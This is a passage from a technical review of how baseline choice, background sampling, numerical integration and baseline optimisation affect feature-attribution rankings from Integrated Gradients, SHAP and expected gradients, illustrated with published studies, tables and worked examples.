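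The same problem can occur with gene expression, which measures how active a gene is and is never negative. With a linear model and a zero baseline on the original scale, each gene pushes the prediction in the same direction in every cell, whether its expression is unusually high or low. In *scATD*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) predict whether individual cancer cells will resist a drug, and they report significant problems in interpreting genes with the default zero baseline.

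Applied studies use widely varying baselines. *MCOF* (2026) ranks candidate markers of disease by their average absolute attribution from an all-zeros baseline, so the score doesn't show whether a marker raises or lowers the prediction. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* (2025) compares each patient with the mean brain scan of cognitively normal people. *Deep learning to predict left ventricular hypertrophy from the electrocardiogram* (2026) compares each person with 1,000 randomly chosen participants. A feature that is common in the study group but rare in healthy people could rank high against a healthy baseline and low against a baseline drawn from the whole group.

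### Scans with the disease marked

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, tested Integrated Gradients against a more precise standard, masks that mark the diseased area in three sets of medical images. They measured how well the method located that area from different baselines. Their preferred baseline is a *counterfactual*, an artificial healthy version of the same patient's image. They generated counterfactuals with a diffusion model and with a variational autoencoder (VAE).

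The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, with the pixels inside the mask as the true cases. A higher area means more of these pixels rank near the top.

| Baseline | Pressure recordings of the oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Ones | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Blurred image | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Uniform noise | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
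| Expected gradients, 50 training images | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual, VAE | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Among the standard baselines, expected gradients did best on the pressure recordings, all-ones on the X-rays and all-zeros on the brain scans, so none was a safe default even within medical imaging. As in the benchmark studies, baselines with equal scores, such as the three that scored 0.21 on the brain scans, may still rank features differently.

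A baseline of zeros scored higher than a baseline of ones on the pressure recordings, although Geiger and colleagues explain why zeros could fail there. The disease can show up as missing pressure waves, which appear in the image as values close to zero, so the area that matters nearly matches the baseline. Given the scores, this can't be the main factor in the results.

The counterfactuals did well across all three datasets, but their design gives them an advantage in this test. Attributions are zero wherever the healthy version matches the original image, whatever the classifier does. Suppose a classifier recognises sick patients by a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, and the generator repairs the lung but leaves the label unchanged. All the attribution will fall on the lung, and a doctor will find the map convincing. Completeness offers a partial safeguard. If repairing the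 lung hardly changes the classifier's output, the attributions sum to almost zero, which suggests the evidence is in the part of the image that stayed the same.

Even the best baselines left 60% of the total attribution outside the mask on the brain scans, 72% on the pressure recordings and 85% on the X-rays. This need not be an error, because a classifier may use information that doctors didn't mark. Geiger and colleagues tested this by keeping only the attributions inside the mask and replacing pixels in order of attribution. The classifier's confidence did not fall especially fast on any dataset. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier used information outside the mask or the replaced pixels disturbed it for other reasons.

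### A reference calculated from known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* separates what a network has learned from what follows from the physics. It uses a network trained to make short-term forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known exactly. For Integrated Gradients, the reference attributions use the same formula and the same kind of baseline, but take the gradients from the equations instead of the network.

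For most methods, the attributions were furthest from their matching reference on the wings of the butterfly-shaped pattern, where small disturbances hardly grow. The network's forecasts tended to be more accurate there, although the relationship was weak. The proposed explanation is that a network can forecast well in a stable region even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities, because its errors don't grow. In an unstable region, good agreement with the equations is stronger evidence that the network has learned the dynamics.

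A ranking that contradicts known physics can therefore correctly describe a network that has learned something else. An analyst who keeps changing the baseline until the list looks right could hide what the network learned. Domain knowledge is better used to choose the baselines in advance, as the cross-sections were in the particle search. If a feature then stays at the top under every sensible baseline, as H_T did, its rank doesn't depend on which baseline the analyst prefers. An unexpected feature that stays at the top deserves a direct test of the kind Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

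## Repeated-sampling experiments: does averaging over many baselines steady the top features?

When no single baseline is clearly right, the obvious remedy is to average attributions over many. SHAP does this with a background distribution, and expected gradients does it for Integrated Gradients. A ranking from one random baseline depends on which baseline was drawn, and averaging reduces that dependence. As more baselines are added, the average settles on the ranking defined by the background distribution.

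Suppose the software draws n baselines independently from the distribution D, and a feature's attribution has standard deviation σ across baselines. The average over n baselines then typically differs from the mean over all of D by about σ/√n, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many baselines. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) give as a guide 100 points for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 for 1%.

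### How many baselines a near-tie needs

An error in the attributions affects the ranking only if it is large enough to swap two features. Let features i and j have positive average attributions that differ by Δ, and let s be the standard deviation of their difference across single baselines. For large n, the sampled averages put the two features in the wrong order with a probability of about

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

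where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the result for Δ = 0.1 and s = 1.

| Baselines | Wrong order | Two independent runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 43% |
| 100 | 16% | 27% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.16% |

A gap like this is not unusual. In a linear model with independent, standardised features, two features that each have a weight of 0.7 have s = 0.99. If their input values are 1.5 and 1.36, their attributions are 1.05 and 0.95.

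To reduce the error to 1%, the analyst needs about 540 baselines when Δ = 0.1 and about 2,160 when Δ = 0.05. A gap of 1 would need only about six, if the normal approximation holds for so few. Adding baselines never resolves an exact tie. The number of baselines a top-k list needs therefore depends mostly on the gap between the features at positions k and k + 1, and hardly at all on the features far above the cut. Several features may also score just below the cut. If three of them each have a 16% chance of overtaking the feature at position k, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 48%.

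Backgrounds of 100 rows are common. According to earlier work quoted by Baniecki and colleagues, two explainers in the SHAP library pick 100 rows at random when the dataset has more than 100. With a background of that size, the nearly tied features in the table come out in the wrong order about one time in six.

An analyst can estimate Δ and s from a pilot run, because a Shapley value against a background set is the average of the values against its members. A pilot with 100 baselines therefore gives 100 differences between the two features. In the example, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of 0.1, as large as Δ itself, so the analyst would learn that the order is unsettled but not how many more baselines would settle it. It may be better to report the two features as tied, since few people would act differently on 1.05 and 0.95.

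### Averaging signed or absolute values

The result also depends on whether the analyst averages attributions with or without their signs. Suppose that half the baselines come from one group of people and half from another:

| Feature | Attribution, first half | Attribution, second half | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | −3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| b | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

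Feature c ranks first by the mean and last by the mean of absolute values. It also ranks last by absolute size against either half of the baselines alone, so averaging over many baselines can rank a feature first even when it ranks last against each one.

SHAP and expected gradients average the signed values. This preserves completeness, so the means in the table add up to 2, the average difference in output. The absolute means add up to 8, which doesn't correspond to any difference in output. The signed mean is the right summary for explaining why the output differs from the background average, but the absolute mean is better for showing which features matter in a typical comparison.

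To compute a global ranking, the software usually averages each input's signed attributions over the baselines, takes the absolute value, and then sums or averages over inputs. This makes a global ranking steadier than the rankings for individual inputs. In a linear model, a feature's global importance is its absolute weight times the average distance between the feature's values and the background mean. This distance is smallest when the background mean equals the feature's median, and it changes little near that point. For a standardised feature with a normal distribution, the mean of a 100-row background typically differs from the true mean by 0.1. This error shifts every individual attribution by a tenth of the weight, but raises the global importance by only 0.5%. Global importance is less stable for skewed features because their mean and median differ.

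### One hundred draws of intensive-care records

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much global rankings change from one background sample to the next in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They used 44,918 admissions from MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified intensive-care records. Of these admissions, 3,958 ended in the patient's death. A neural network with two hidden layers predicted death from age, blood pressure, platelet count and similar measurements. The researchers used 70% of the records for training and for drawing backgrounds, and explained the predictions for the remaining 13,476 with DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's tool for neural networks.

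Yuan and colleagues drew 100 backgrounds at each size of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 1,000 records. Each background produced one ranking of the features by summed absolute attribution, giving 4,950 pairs of rankings per size. They split both rankings in each pair into quarters and compared the matching quarters using Jaccard similarity, which ignores the order within a quarter, and a score adapted from the machine-translation measure BLEU, which depends on that order. The BLEU score is the fourth root of the share of neighbouring pairs of features in one quarter that are also neighbours, in the same order, in the other. If one quarter reads a, b, c and the other a, c, b, the Jaccard similarity is 1 and the BLEU score is 0.

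| Score and background size | Average | Top quarter | Second | Third | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, 100 | 0.868 | 0.903 | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.950 |
| Jaccard, 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.993 |
| BLEU, 100 | 0.432 | 0.478 | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.619 |
| BLEU, 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.476 | 0.624 | 0.818 |

Larger backgrounds gave steadier rankings on both scores, but the gain at the top was modest. The paper's results cover 21 variables, so the top quarter holds about five, and replacing one of them lowers the Jaccard similarity to 4/6. Given the average scores, membership of the top quarter therefore differed in at most 29% of pairs with 100 records and at most 19% with 1,000. The order within the top quarter was less steady. A BLEU score of 1 requires the same variables in the same order, so the average of 0.657 with 1,000 records means at least a third of the pairs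 still differed.

This is slower than the near-tie formula predicts. If the gap between two features stays fixed, disagreement in 29% of pairs with 100 baselines should fall below 1% with 1,000. The reason is unclear because Yuan and colleagues do not report the gaps. Small backgrounds may slightly inflate the absolute values, which would make the gap depend on the background size.

Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as U-shaped and conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in between. Much of the U may come from how the quarters are arranged, because a middle quarter can exchange variables with two neighbours, but the top and bottom quarters with only one. With 100 records, the top quarter's Jaccard similarity is 0.097 below 1 and the bottom quarter's is 0.050 below. If exchanges across the middle of the list lower each middle quarter's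 similarity by another 0.117, the second quarter should be 0.214 below 1 and the third 0.167 below. The actual figures are 0.213 and 0.168. On this measure, the boundary below the top quarter was nearly as unsteady as the one in the middle of the list, and only the bottom of the ranking was clearly more reliable.

The variance of the attributions fell roughly as theory predicts. Going from 100 records to 1,000 should divide it by 10, and it fell by a factor of between 5 (heart rate) and 23 (sodium). For platelet count, the variance summed over the 13,476 patients was 325 with 100 records and 23 with 1,000, which means a typical deviation per patient of about 0.16 and 0.04 respectively. The model's output is a probability between 0 and 1, so deviations of this size could easily reorder a single patient's feature ranking, but Yuan and colleagues compared only global rankings.

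They recommend using the largest background that computing time allows, perhaps the entire training set, and suggest timing a run with 100 records first because run time grows in proportion to background size. They acknowledge that they studied one dataset and one network, with 100 draws per size, and did not determine an optimal size.

On other data, a much smaller background can be enough to steady the ranking. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a binder made from industrial slag, computed Shapley values with background sizes of 50, 100, 150 and 200, using ten random splits of the data and four sets of input features. The global rankings were very similar at every size, and the study concludes that they had converged by 200. However, it averaged each feature's importance over the ten splits before comparing the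 sizes, which removes much of the noise in a single run. Going from 50 to 200 also only halves the sampling error. The two studies don't contradict each other, since widely spaced importances would keep their order even with a small background.

In this field, "sample size" can refer to the observations being explained rather than the background sample. *φ-Table* (2025) compares global SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 explained observations with a reference ranking from up to 600, using top-k overlap and rank correlation, and finds the rankings already stable at the small sizes. Rankings that are stable in this respect can still change when the analyst draws a new background.

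### Expected gradients as a remedy

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients partly to avoid an arbitrary choice of baseline. Integrated Gradients would need a separate integral for each baseline. For every gradient it computes, expected gradients draws a new baseline and a new point on the line between that baseline and the input, then averages the results. The attributions add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the baselines.

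Erion and colleagues mainly wanted to train networks whose attributions have desirable properties, such as similar values for neighbouring pixels. They found that one random baseline per training example was enough for this, because the errors average out over many training steps. That finding doesn't apply to explaining a single prediction, which has no later steps to average over. They used 100 samples for their own attribution maps.

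Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmark scores, using synthetic data with correlated features. The scores measure how the output or accuracy changes when the top-ranked features are kept or removed. Expected gradients did better on 17 of the 18, which they report as highly significant (p = 0.00007). That calculation treats the scores as 18 independent trials, although they are variations on the same test, with three ways of masking features and three ways of using the signs. The margins over Integrated Gradients were also small. On one typical score, expected gradients got 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. None of the scores measures whether a second draw of baselines would produce the same top features.

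*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that expected gradients also converges more slowly than Integrated Gradients with the same number of samples. The function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat shows why. At x = 2 with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the correct attribution of 1 with 100 evenly spaced points. Expected gradients picks its points at random, and each gives 2 on the rising half of the line or 0 on the flat half. The average of 100 such values has a standard error of 0.1, even with a fixed baseline. Random baselines add further variation.

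The article used 500 samples for every kind of baseline, and notes that this makes the comparison hard to judge because constant baselines need fewer samples. It leaves a comparison across sample sizes to future work and calls it subjective whether attributions that aren't blind to one colour are worth the slower convergence.

### A better sample of the same size

Random draws represent a distribution inefficiently, because a sample can easily contain too many similar cases and miss others. Baniecki and colleagues replace them with a method they call "compress then explain", in which an algorithm called kernel thinning selects a small subset of the data whose distribution is as close as possible to the full dataset's. The algorithm measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average on the subset and its average on the full dataset,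 across a class of smooth functions. They prove that, for a model with bounded output, the error in the value of any group of present features is at most a constant times this discrepancy.

Baniecki and colleagues tested compression on more than 50 datasets, keeping about √n of n rows and repeating each experiment 33 times. Their reference explanations used the full validation set or, for large datasets, a subset 20 times the size of the compressed sample. On five standard tabular datasets, compression lowered the average error of SHAP and a related global method by 20–45% compared with random sampling, and the results varied about half as much between repeats. It also identified more of the true top features on all five datasets, though they show this only in plots. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, while running KernelSHAP on about 9,000 inputs with 128 background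 rows took half an hour.

Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it by 40% would take about 2.8 times as many random baselines. This fits the paper's claim that compression matches random sampling with a half to a third as many rows. If the same gain applied to the near-tie with Δ = 0.1 and s = 1, the probability of the wrong order with 100 baselines would fall from 16% to about 5%. The order of a closer pair would still be uncertain, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* still found frequent changes in the top three with compressed backgrounds of 100 rows.

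An analyst who draws a random background can keep changing the random seed until an unwanted feature drops out of the top three. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that compression could also reduce this kind of manipulation, though an analyst could still choose which dataset to compress.

### Choosing a distribution instead of a baseline

The main objection to averaging is that the analyst now has to choose a distribution of baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises this objection and asks, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" Averaging over flat colours, for instance, requires the analyst to decide which colours to include and justify the choice.

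Averaging over more baselines doesn't settle which background population to sample from, and it makes the effect of that choice more certain. For example, suppose a linear model adds two features, a and b, and the input is (3, 2). In one population the features average 1 and 0.5, so their average attributions are 2 and 1.5, and a ranks first. In another they average 2.5 and 0, so the attributions are 0.5 and 2, and b ranks first. If the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, rankings by signed attribution disagree about 60% of the time when each uses a single random baseline from its population. When each averages over 100 baselines, they disagree almost every time.

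The particle search by Bardhan and colleagues comes closest to this comparison on a trained network, because reweighting the background processes moved the jet masses well down the list. Both averages used the same 200 or so collisions, so different draws cannot explain the reordering. But the weighted average may have been poorly sampled. If two of the ten processes carried 90% of the weight, split equally between them, the 200 collisions would be worth only about 49 equally weighted ones. The near-tie with Δ = 0.1 and s = 1 would then come out wrong 24% of the time, versus 8% for the equal average. Bardhan and colleagues do not report repeating the analysis with fresh collisions, which would show how much of the difference between the two lists persists.

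The best defence of expected gradients is that using the training data as the background adds no new assumption, because supervised learning already assumes that training data and future inputs come from the same distribution. This background suits a reader who wants to know how an input differs from a typical case, but not a loan applicant who wants to be compared with successful applicants. The training data may also be a poor guide to what is typical, because analysts often add or duplicate rare cases before training. If a fraud model is trained on equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent payments, half of the payments in its background will be fraudulent.

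A distribution also contains assumptions about how features vary together. Uniform and Gaussian noise treat every pixel as independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that expected gradients with Gaussian noise around the image is almost the same as SmoothGrad, a method known for its smooth maps that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The article suggests that the maps may look smooth because independent noise stops the network from relying on one pixel out of a group of similar ones. If so, part of the smoothness comes from the noise, and a smooth map is not evidence that the ranking would stay the same under a different distribution.

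Some later methods try to choose the baselines more carefully. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights each baseline in the average by a fitness score. The weights amount to a new distribution, so the score determines which ranking the average converges to. By default the method uses six baselines, which even with equal weights would put the near-tie in the wrong order about 40% of the time. Among other measures, the study compares its attributions with those of expected gradients using a deletion score, which doesn't measure how much the ranking varies between draws. Summarising the background with K-means clustering also changes the distribution. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that the resulting rankings were steadier between runs but often further from the ranking for the full background.

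Martino and Tschiatschek use an output with equal probabilities for all classes as the reference, rather than a distribution of inputs. They note that other references may suit other purposes, such as an output that favours one alternative class or one that is tied between two. A doctor deciding between two diagnoses might prefer the tie to a reference that makes every disease equally likely, and different features may explain the move away from each reference.

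## Separating the effect of the baseline from sampling and optimisation noise

Two rankings made with different baselines can differ for reasons unrelated to the baselines. Most attribution software draws random samples or approximates an integral, so a second run with the same baseline may also reorder the features. Before concluding that the baseline changed the ranking, an analyst needs to know how much the ranking varies when the baseline stays the same.

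| Source of change | How to hold it fixed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended baseline or background distribution | Keep the same reference | Change it on purpose and hold the rest fixed |
| Finite draw from the distribution | Save and reuse the rows, or use the whole dataset | Draw new rows |
| Sampling of feature coalitions | Evaluate every coalition, or save the sampled ones | Sample new coalitions with the same rows |
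| Numerical integration | Keep the same steps and the same rule | Double the number of steps |
| Optimisation, if software searches for the baseline | Save the baseline it finds and reuse it | Restart the search |
| Model training | Save the trained model | Retrain with a new random seed |

A coalition is a group of present features, written S in the Shapley formula. Software can evaluate all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions for ten features, but it usually samples from the 65,536 coalitions for sixteen.

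Few methods involve all six sources. Integrated Gradients with one chosen baseline involves no random sampling, so when Mamalakis and colleagues changed the baseline for their temperature map, only integration error could have added to the effect. SHAP results with a sampled background depend on which rows are drawn and often on which coalitions are sampled.

Holding a source of noise fixed does not remove its error. An analyst who always sets the random seed to 0 gets the same 100 background rows and the same list of top-ranked features every time. The list still contains the error from that one draw, but comparing runs cannot reveal it because every run shares it.

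Retraining is a separate source of variation from run-to-run noise, because a retrained model is a different model and may actually rely on other features, even if it is just as accurate.

### Why a small completeness gap does not certify a ranking

Software for Integrated Gradients often reports the completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and f(x) − f(x′). A small gap shows that the sum is accurate, but errors in the individual attributions can cancel. Consider this function, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1):

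$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 0.1x_1 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$$

The exact attributions are 1.1 for x₁ and 1.0 for x₂. Suppose that the software divides the line into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the start of each. It then computes

$$\phi_1 = 1.1 - \frac{1}{m}, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 + \frac{1}{m}$$

With ten steps, the attributions are 1.0 and 1.1, so x₂ wrongly ranks first. Their sum is 2.1, which is exactly f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). The gap is zero for every m because the gradient for x₁ rises along the line at the same rate as the gradient for x₂ falls, so the two errors are equal and opposite. The order is still wrong whenever m is below 20.

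*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) gives the general result that, for a smooth function, the completeness gap equals the error in integrating the sum of all features' terms. On this basis, the paper treats the gap as a proxy for integration error, which is reasonable for the total but not for each feature. A large gap is more informative than a small one because, if the sum of d attributions is off by g, at least one attribution must be off by g/d or more.

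A more direct check is to double the number of steps and compare the results. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, measures both the completeness gap and the correlation between the attributions from m and 2m steps. The attributions seemed to stabilise after only four steps. At 64 steps, they accounted for 99.99% of the change in the prediction, and the paper therefore treats them as the true values. The correlation between step counts supports this better than the 99.99% figure does. However, it is a Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the largest attributions and can stay high even when two features with similar attributions swap ranks.

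Features can keep the same order when the number of steps doubles and still change places with more steps. In the example above, x₂ ranks first with both five and ten steps. But each attribution moves by 0.1, as much as the difference between the two features at ten steps, so the analyst can tell that the order is not yet settled.

A large gap is equally hard to dismiss. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) changes the path so that it follows a causal model of the data. On a dataset with 6,941 features, its median gap was 0.0675, compared with 0.0033 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The paper argues that a gap of this size is unlikely to affect its evaluation, which depends only on the ranking. That may be true, but it depends on how the error is distributed across features and how close their scores are, and the gap gives only the total error. The paper also shows, on synthetic data, that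 the relative gap roughly halves when the number of steps doubles. Comparing the top features in the same runs would test the argument directly.

The number of steps needed varies with the model. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. Falcon, Llama and Mistral settled at around 500, above the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient in most cases. Qwen was more variable, and the researchers used 1,000 steps for it. For concept scores, however, De Santis and colleagues found near-perfect rank agreement between 20 steps and 300. Concept scores add up attributions over many locations, so some of the errors can cancel within each score, which would not happen in a ranking of individual pixels.

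### When software searches for the baseline

An optimised baseline adds another source of error, because the search for it may stop before reaching its target. Martino and Tschiatschek, whose target is equal probabilities for all classes, measure this error separately from the error in integrating along the path. The completeness gap measures only the integration error, so it can be small even when the search ends far from the target.

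In their tests, the two kinds of error moved in opposite directions. Limiting how far the input could move in one step reduced the relative completeness gap from 7.8% to 1.1% on the image classifier ResNet-18 and from 26% to 1.4% on VGG-19, another image classifier. But the limit also tended to leave the endpoint further from equal probabilities, and the model's outputs followed the planned route less closely. On ResNet-18, their average distance from that route rose from 0.05 to 0.20. An analyst who looked only at completeness would prefer the limit and not notice that the attributions were now relative to a different baseline.

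How close the search gets to equal class probabilities also depends on the model. Martino and Tschiatschek measure the remaining distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when all the probabilities are equal and about 6.9 when one of 1,000 classes has all the probability. Without the limit on step length, the average was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for ResNet-50. Both networks had the same intended reference, but ResNet-50's baselines were less neutral on average, so a difference between the networks' rankings could come partly from the search.

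*IG2* (2024) also optimises both the path and the baseline, and its attributions depended on the step size of that search. Small steps tended to give cleaner but incomplete attributions, and large steps complete but noisier ones. Adding more steps hardly changed the attributions once the search had nearly converged.

More computation will not always remove this variation. Many different inputs can make a model equally unsure, so two searches may find different baselines that both fit the definition. These baselines can produce different feature rankings, as the two baselines with equal outputs did in the x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃ example. The variation then comes from an incomplete definition of the baseline. The remedy is to add a criterion, such as the neutral input closest to the original, or to report the range of rankings over several searches.

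### Repeated SHAP runs with the same model and background data

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how much SHAP rankings vary when nobody deliberately changes the background distribution. Its opening example is a loan applicant whom a model rates as a bad risk with probability 0.94. One SHAP run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features. Another run, with the same model and applicant, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history as the top three.

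| Feature | Median attribution | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 |

This applicant is an extreme case. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, whereas the median applicant in the same dataset had three features that did so in at least four.

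The study uses a *dual-seed protocol* to compare two sources of variation. One random seed controls model training and selection, and the other controls which background rows are drawn. The researchers vary one seed while holding the other fixed. Five runs give ten pairs of rankings for each input. The study covers five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a multilayer perceptron and the FT-Transformer, which is a transformer for tabular data. The main experiments use 100 background rows.

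The table shows how often two runs with the same trained model had different sets of top-three features. The figures are for the FT-Transformer, explained using KernelSHAP with randomly drawn backgrounds.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Top-three set differs | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | Model training, generally |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | Model training, generally |
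| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | Explanation |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Explanation |

Retraining generally mattered more on the two small datasets, with exceptions for some models. This fits the idea that models vary more when trained on little data. Background draws also overlap more in a small dataset. Two samples of 100 rows from the 313 Diabetes training records share about 32 rows on average, while two samples of the same size from the 36,000 Give Me Some Credit records rarely share any.

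On Give Me Some Credit, the changes often reached the top feature, which differed in 43% of pairs, compared with 4% for German Credit and 6% for Diabetes. For 68% of the people in the test set, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. An analyst who compared two baselines on this model with one run each, and found a different top three for half the people, could not distinguish that result from no baseline effect.

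Rankings were generally more stable for confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) than for predictions near 0.5. For several models on Give Me Some Credit, however, the confident predictions had less stable rankings. The paper's tentative explanation is that the attributions for these predictions can be small and close together.

Other ways of computing Shapley values were also noisy. On Diabetes, conditional filling-in with 1,000 random samples gave a different top feature in 5–6% of pairs, compared with 7–9% for the usual method. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top-three sets differed in 78–84% of pairs, even though the software kept only ten features in each explanation.

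### Reference models for random disagreement

To judge whether a disagreement is large, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares it with two models of random explanations. The *Dirichlet* model is for the size of the attributions. It randomly divides a fixed total T = 0.4 among d features, with an average share h going to a leading group of r features. For two independent divisions X and Y, the expected squared distance is

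$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2 = \frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{h^2}{r}-\frac{(1-h)^2}{d-r}\right)$$

where a larger κ keeps the divisions closer to the average. The study tries several values of h and κ and uses the lowest result as its threshold. For German Credit, with d = 16 and r = 5, this is about 0.13.

In the main experiments with 100 background rows, almost no pair of explanations was that far apart. But a ranking can change completely within that distance. For example, swapping the attributions of 0.050 and 0.042 in the applicant's table changes the explanation by only 0.011. Comparison with the Dirichlet threshold therefore shows that the attributions moved little relative to a random division of 0.4, but the top-ranked features may still change often.

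The *Mallows* model is for the order. It starts from a shared ranking and makes each other ranking less likely the more pairs of features it puts in the opposite order:

$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,\text{number of reversed pairs}}$$

When q = 0, all rankings are identical, and they vary more as q increases. The study uses q values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and again takes the lowest average distance as the threshold. For the top three features of German Credit, the threshold is a Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.298. Replacing one of the three features gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in the top-three set exceeds the threshold.

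As the paper notes, the percentages above the Mallows threshold therefore measure only how often a change occurred. They do not show that SHAP varied more than the reference model. A direct calculation with q = 0.3 gives different top-three sets for about 57% of random pairs, more than any of the four percentages in the table. The paper presents its thresholds as descriptive, not as tests of significance. The frequencies still matter because a person who asks twice may get different reasons, whatever the reference model predicts.

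### Coalition sampling and K-means backgrounds

The researchers acknowledge that their dual-seed protocol did not fully control coalition sampling. Their KernelSHAP runs evaluated at most 1,024 coalitions. When these were only a sample of the possible coalitions, the seed meant to fix the choice had no effect. The researchers therefore do not attribute all the variation between explanations to the background rows. They also do not claim to have controlled the internal randomness of Permutation SHAP, the other estimator they tested.

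For KernelSHAP, this caveat mainly affects German Credit and the heart-rhythm data, because the budget covered every coalition for the other datasets. When the full training set was used as the background, which left no rows to sample, the disagreement on Diabetes fell to zero after rounding. On German Credit, the neural networks still had different top-three sets in about 9–13% of pairs, probably because the software evaluated only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions. A larger background reduces the noise from drawing rows but not the noise from sampling coalitions. On Give Me Some Credit, where the software could evaluate every coalition, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the changes for the FT-Transformer from 49% to 19%.

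K-means gave steadier rankings, but they were often further from the full-data ranking. It replaces the training data with 100 cluster centres and rounds each value in a centre to the nearest value that occurs in the data, so a centre's combination of values may not match any real person. The study compared the top three features from each method with those obtained using the full training set as the background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, they differed in 89% of comparisons for K-means, 16% for the compression method of Baniecki and colleagues, and 6% for random rows. Across all five kinds of model, the K-means figure ranged from 78% to 90%.

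The effect of the background is easiest to isolate in the decision tree. For some of the neural networks, the sampled and full-background runs implied different model outputs for the same input, by as much as 0.22 on Give Me Some Credit, so the change of background may not be the only reason the attributions differ.

The random rows and the full dataset represent the same distribution, so their 6% disagreement is sampling noise. Noise of that size cannot explain the 89% disagreement for K-means, most of which must come from the change of distribution. An analyst who judged the methods only by agreement between runs would choose K-means without realising that its ranking was based on a different baseline distribution.

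### Testing whether a rank is settled

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether sampling noise could account for the order of the top features in a single explanation. Each attribution is an average of random samples, so the software can estimate its standard error. The test asks whether the leading feature is far enough ahead of all the others. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test confirms the leader if

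$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2/n_i+s_j^2/n_j}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

Here i is the leader, j the runner-up, s the standard deviation of a feature's samples, n their number and α the accepted error rate. The test uses α/2 rather than α because the analyst picks the leader after seeing the results. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 1.96. Two features that differ by 0.1 and have standard deviations of 0.7 would need about 380 samples each.

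The procedure confirms an ordered list by testing first place, then second place, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A separate procedure tests whether the top K features are the right set, regardless of their order.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried both procedures on neural networks for five tabular datasets. They explained each of 30 inputs per dataset 50 times and counted how often a procedure confirmed a wrong result, treating the most common result as correct. The table shows how the highest error rate for any input ranged across datasets, procedures and two Shapley estimators.

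| Accepted error rate | Highest observed error rates |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0–4% |
| 10% | 0–8% |
| 20% | 2–12% |

The error rates always stayed within the limit, but the tests often confirmed very little of the ranking. On German Credit, more than a quarter of the inputs did not have even their top feature confirmed at the 5% level. The median number of confirmed places in the ranking was one at that level and two at the 20% level.

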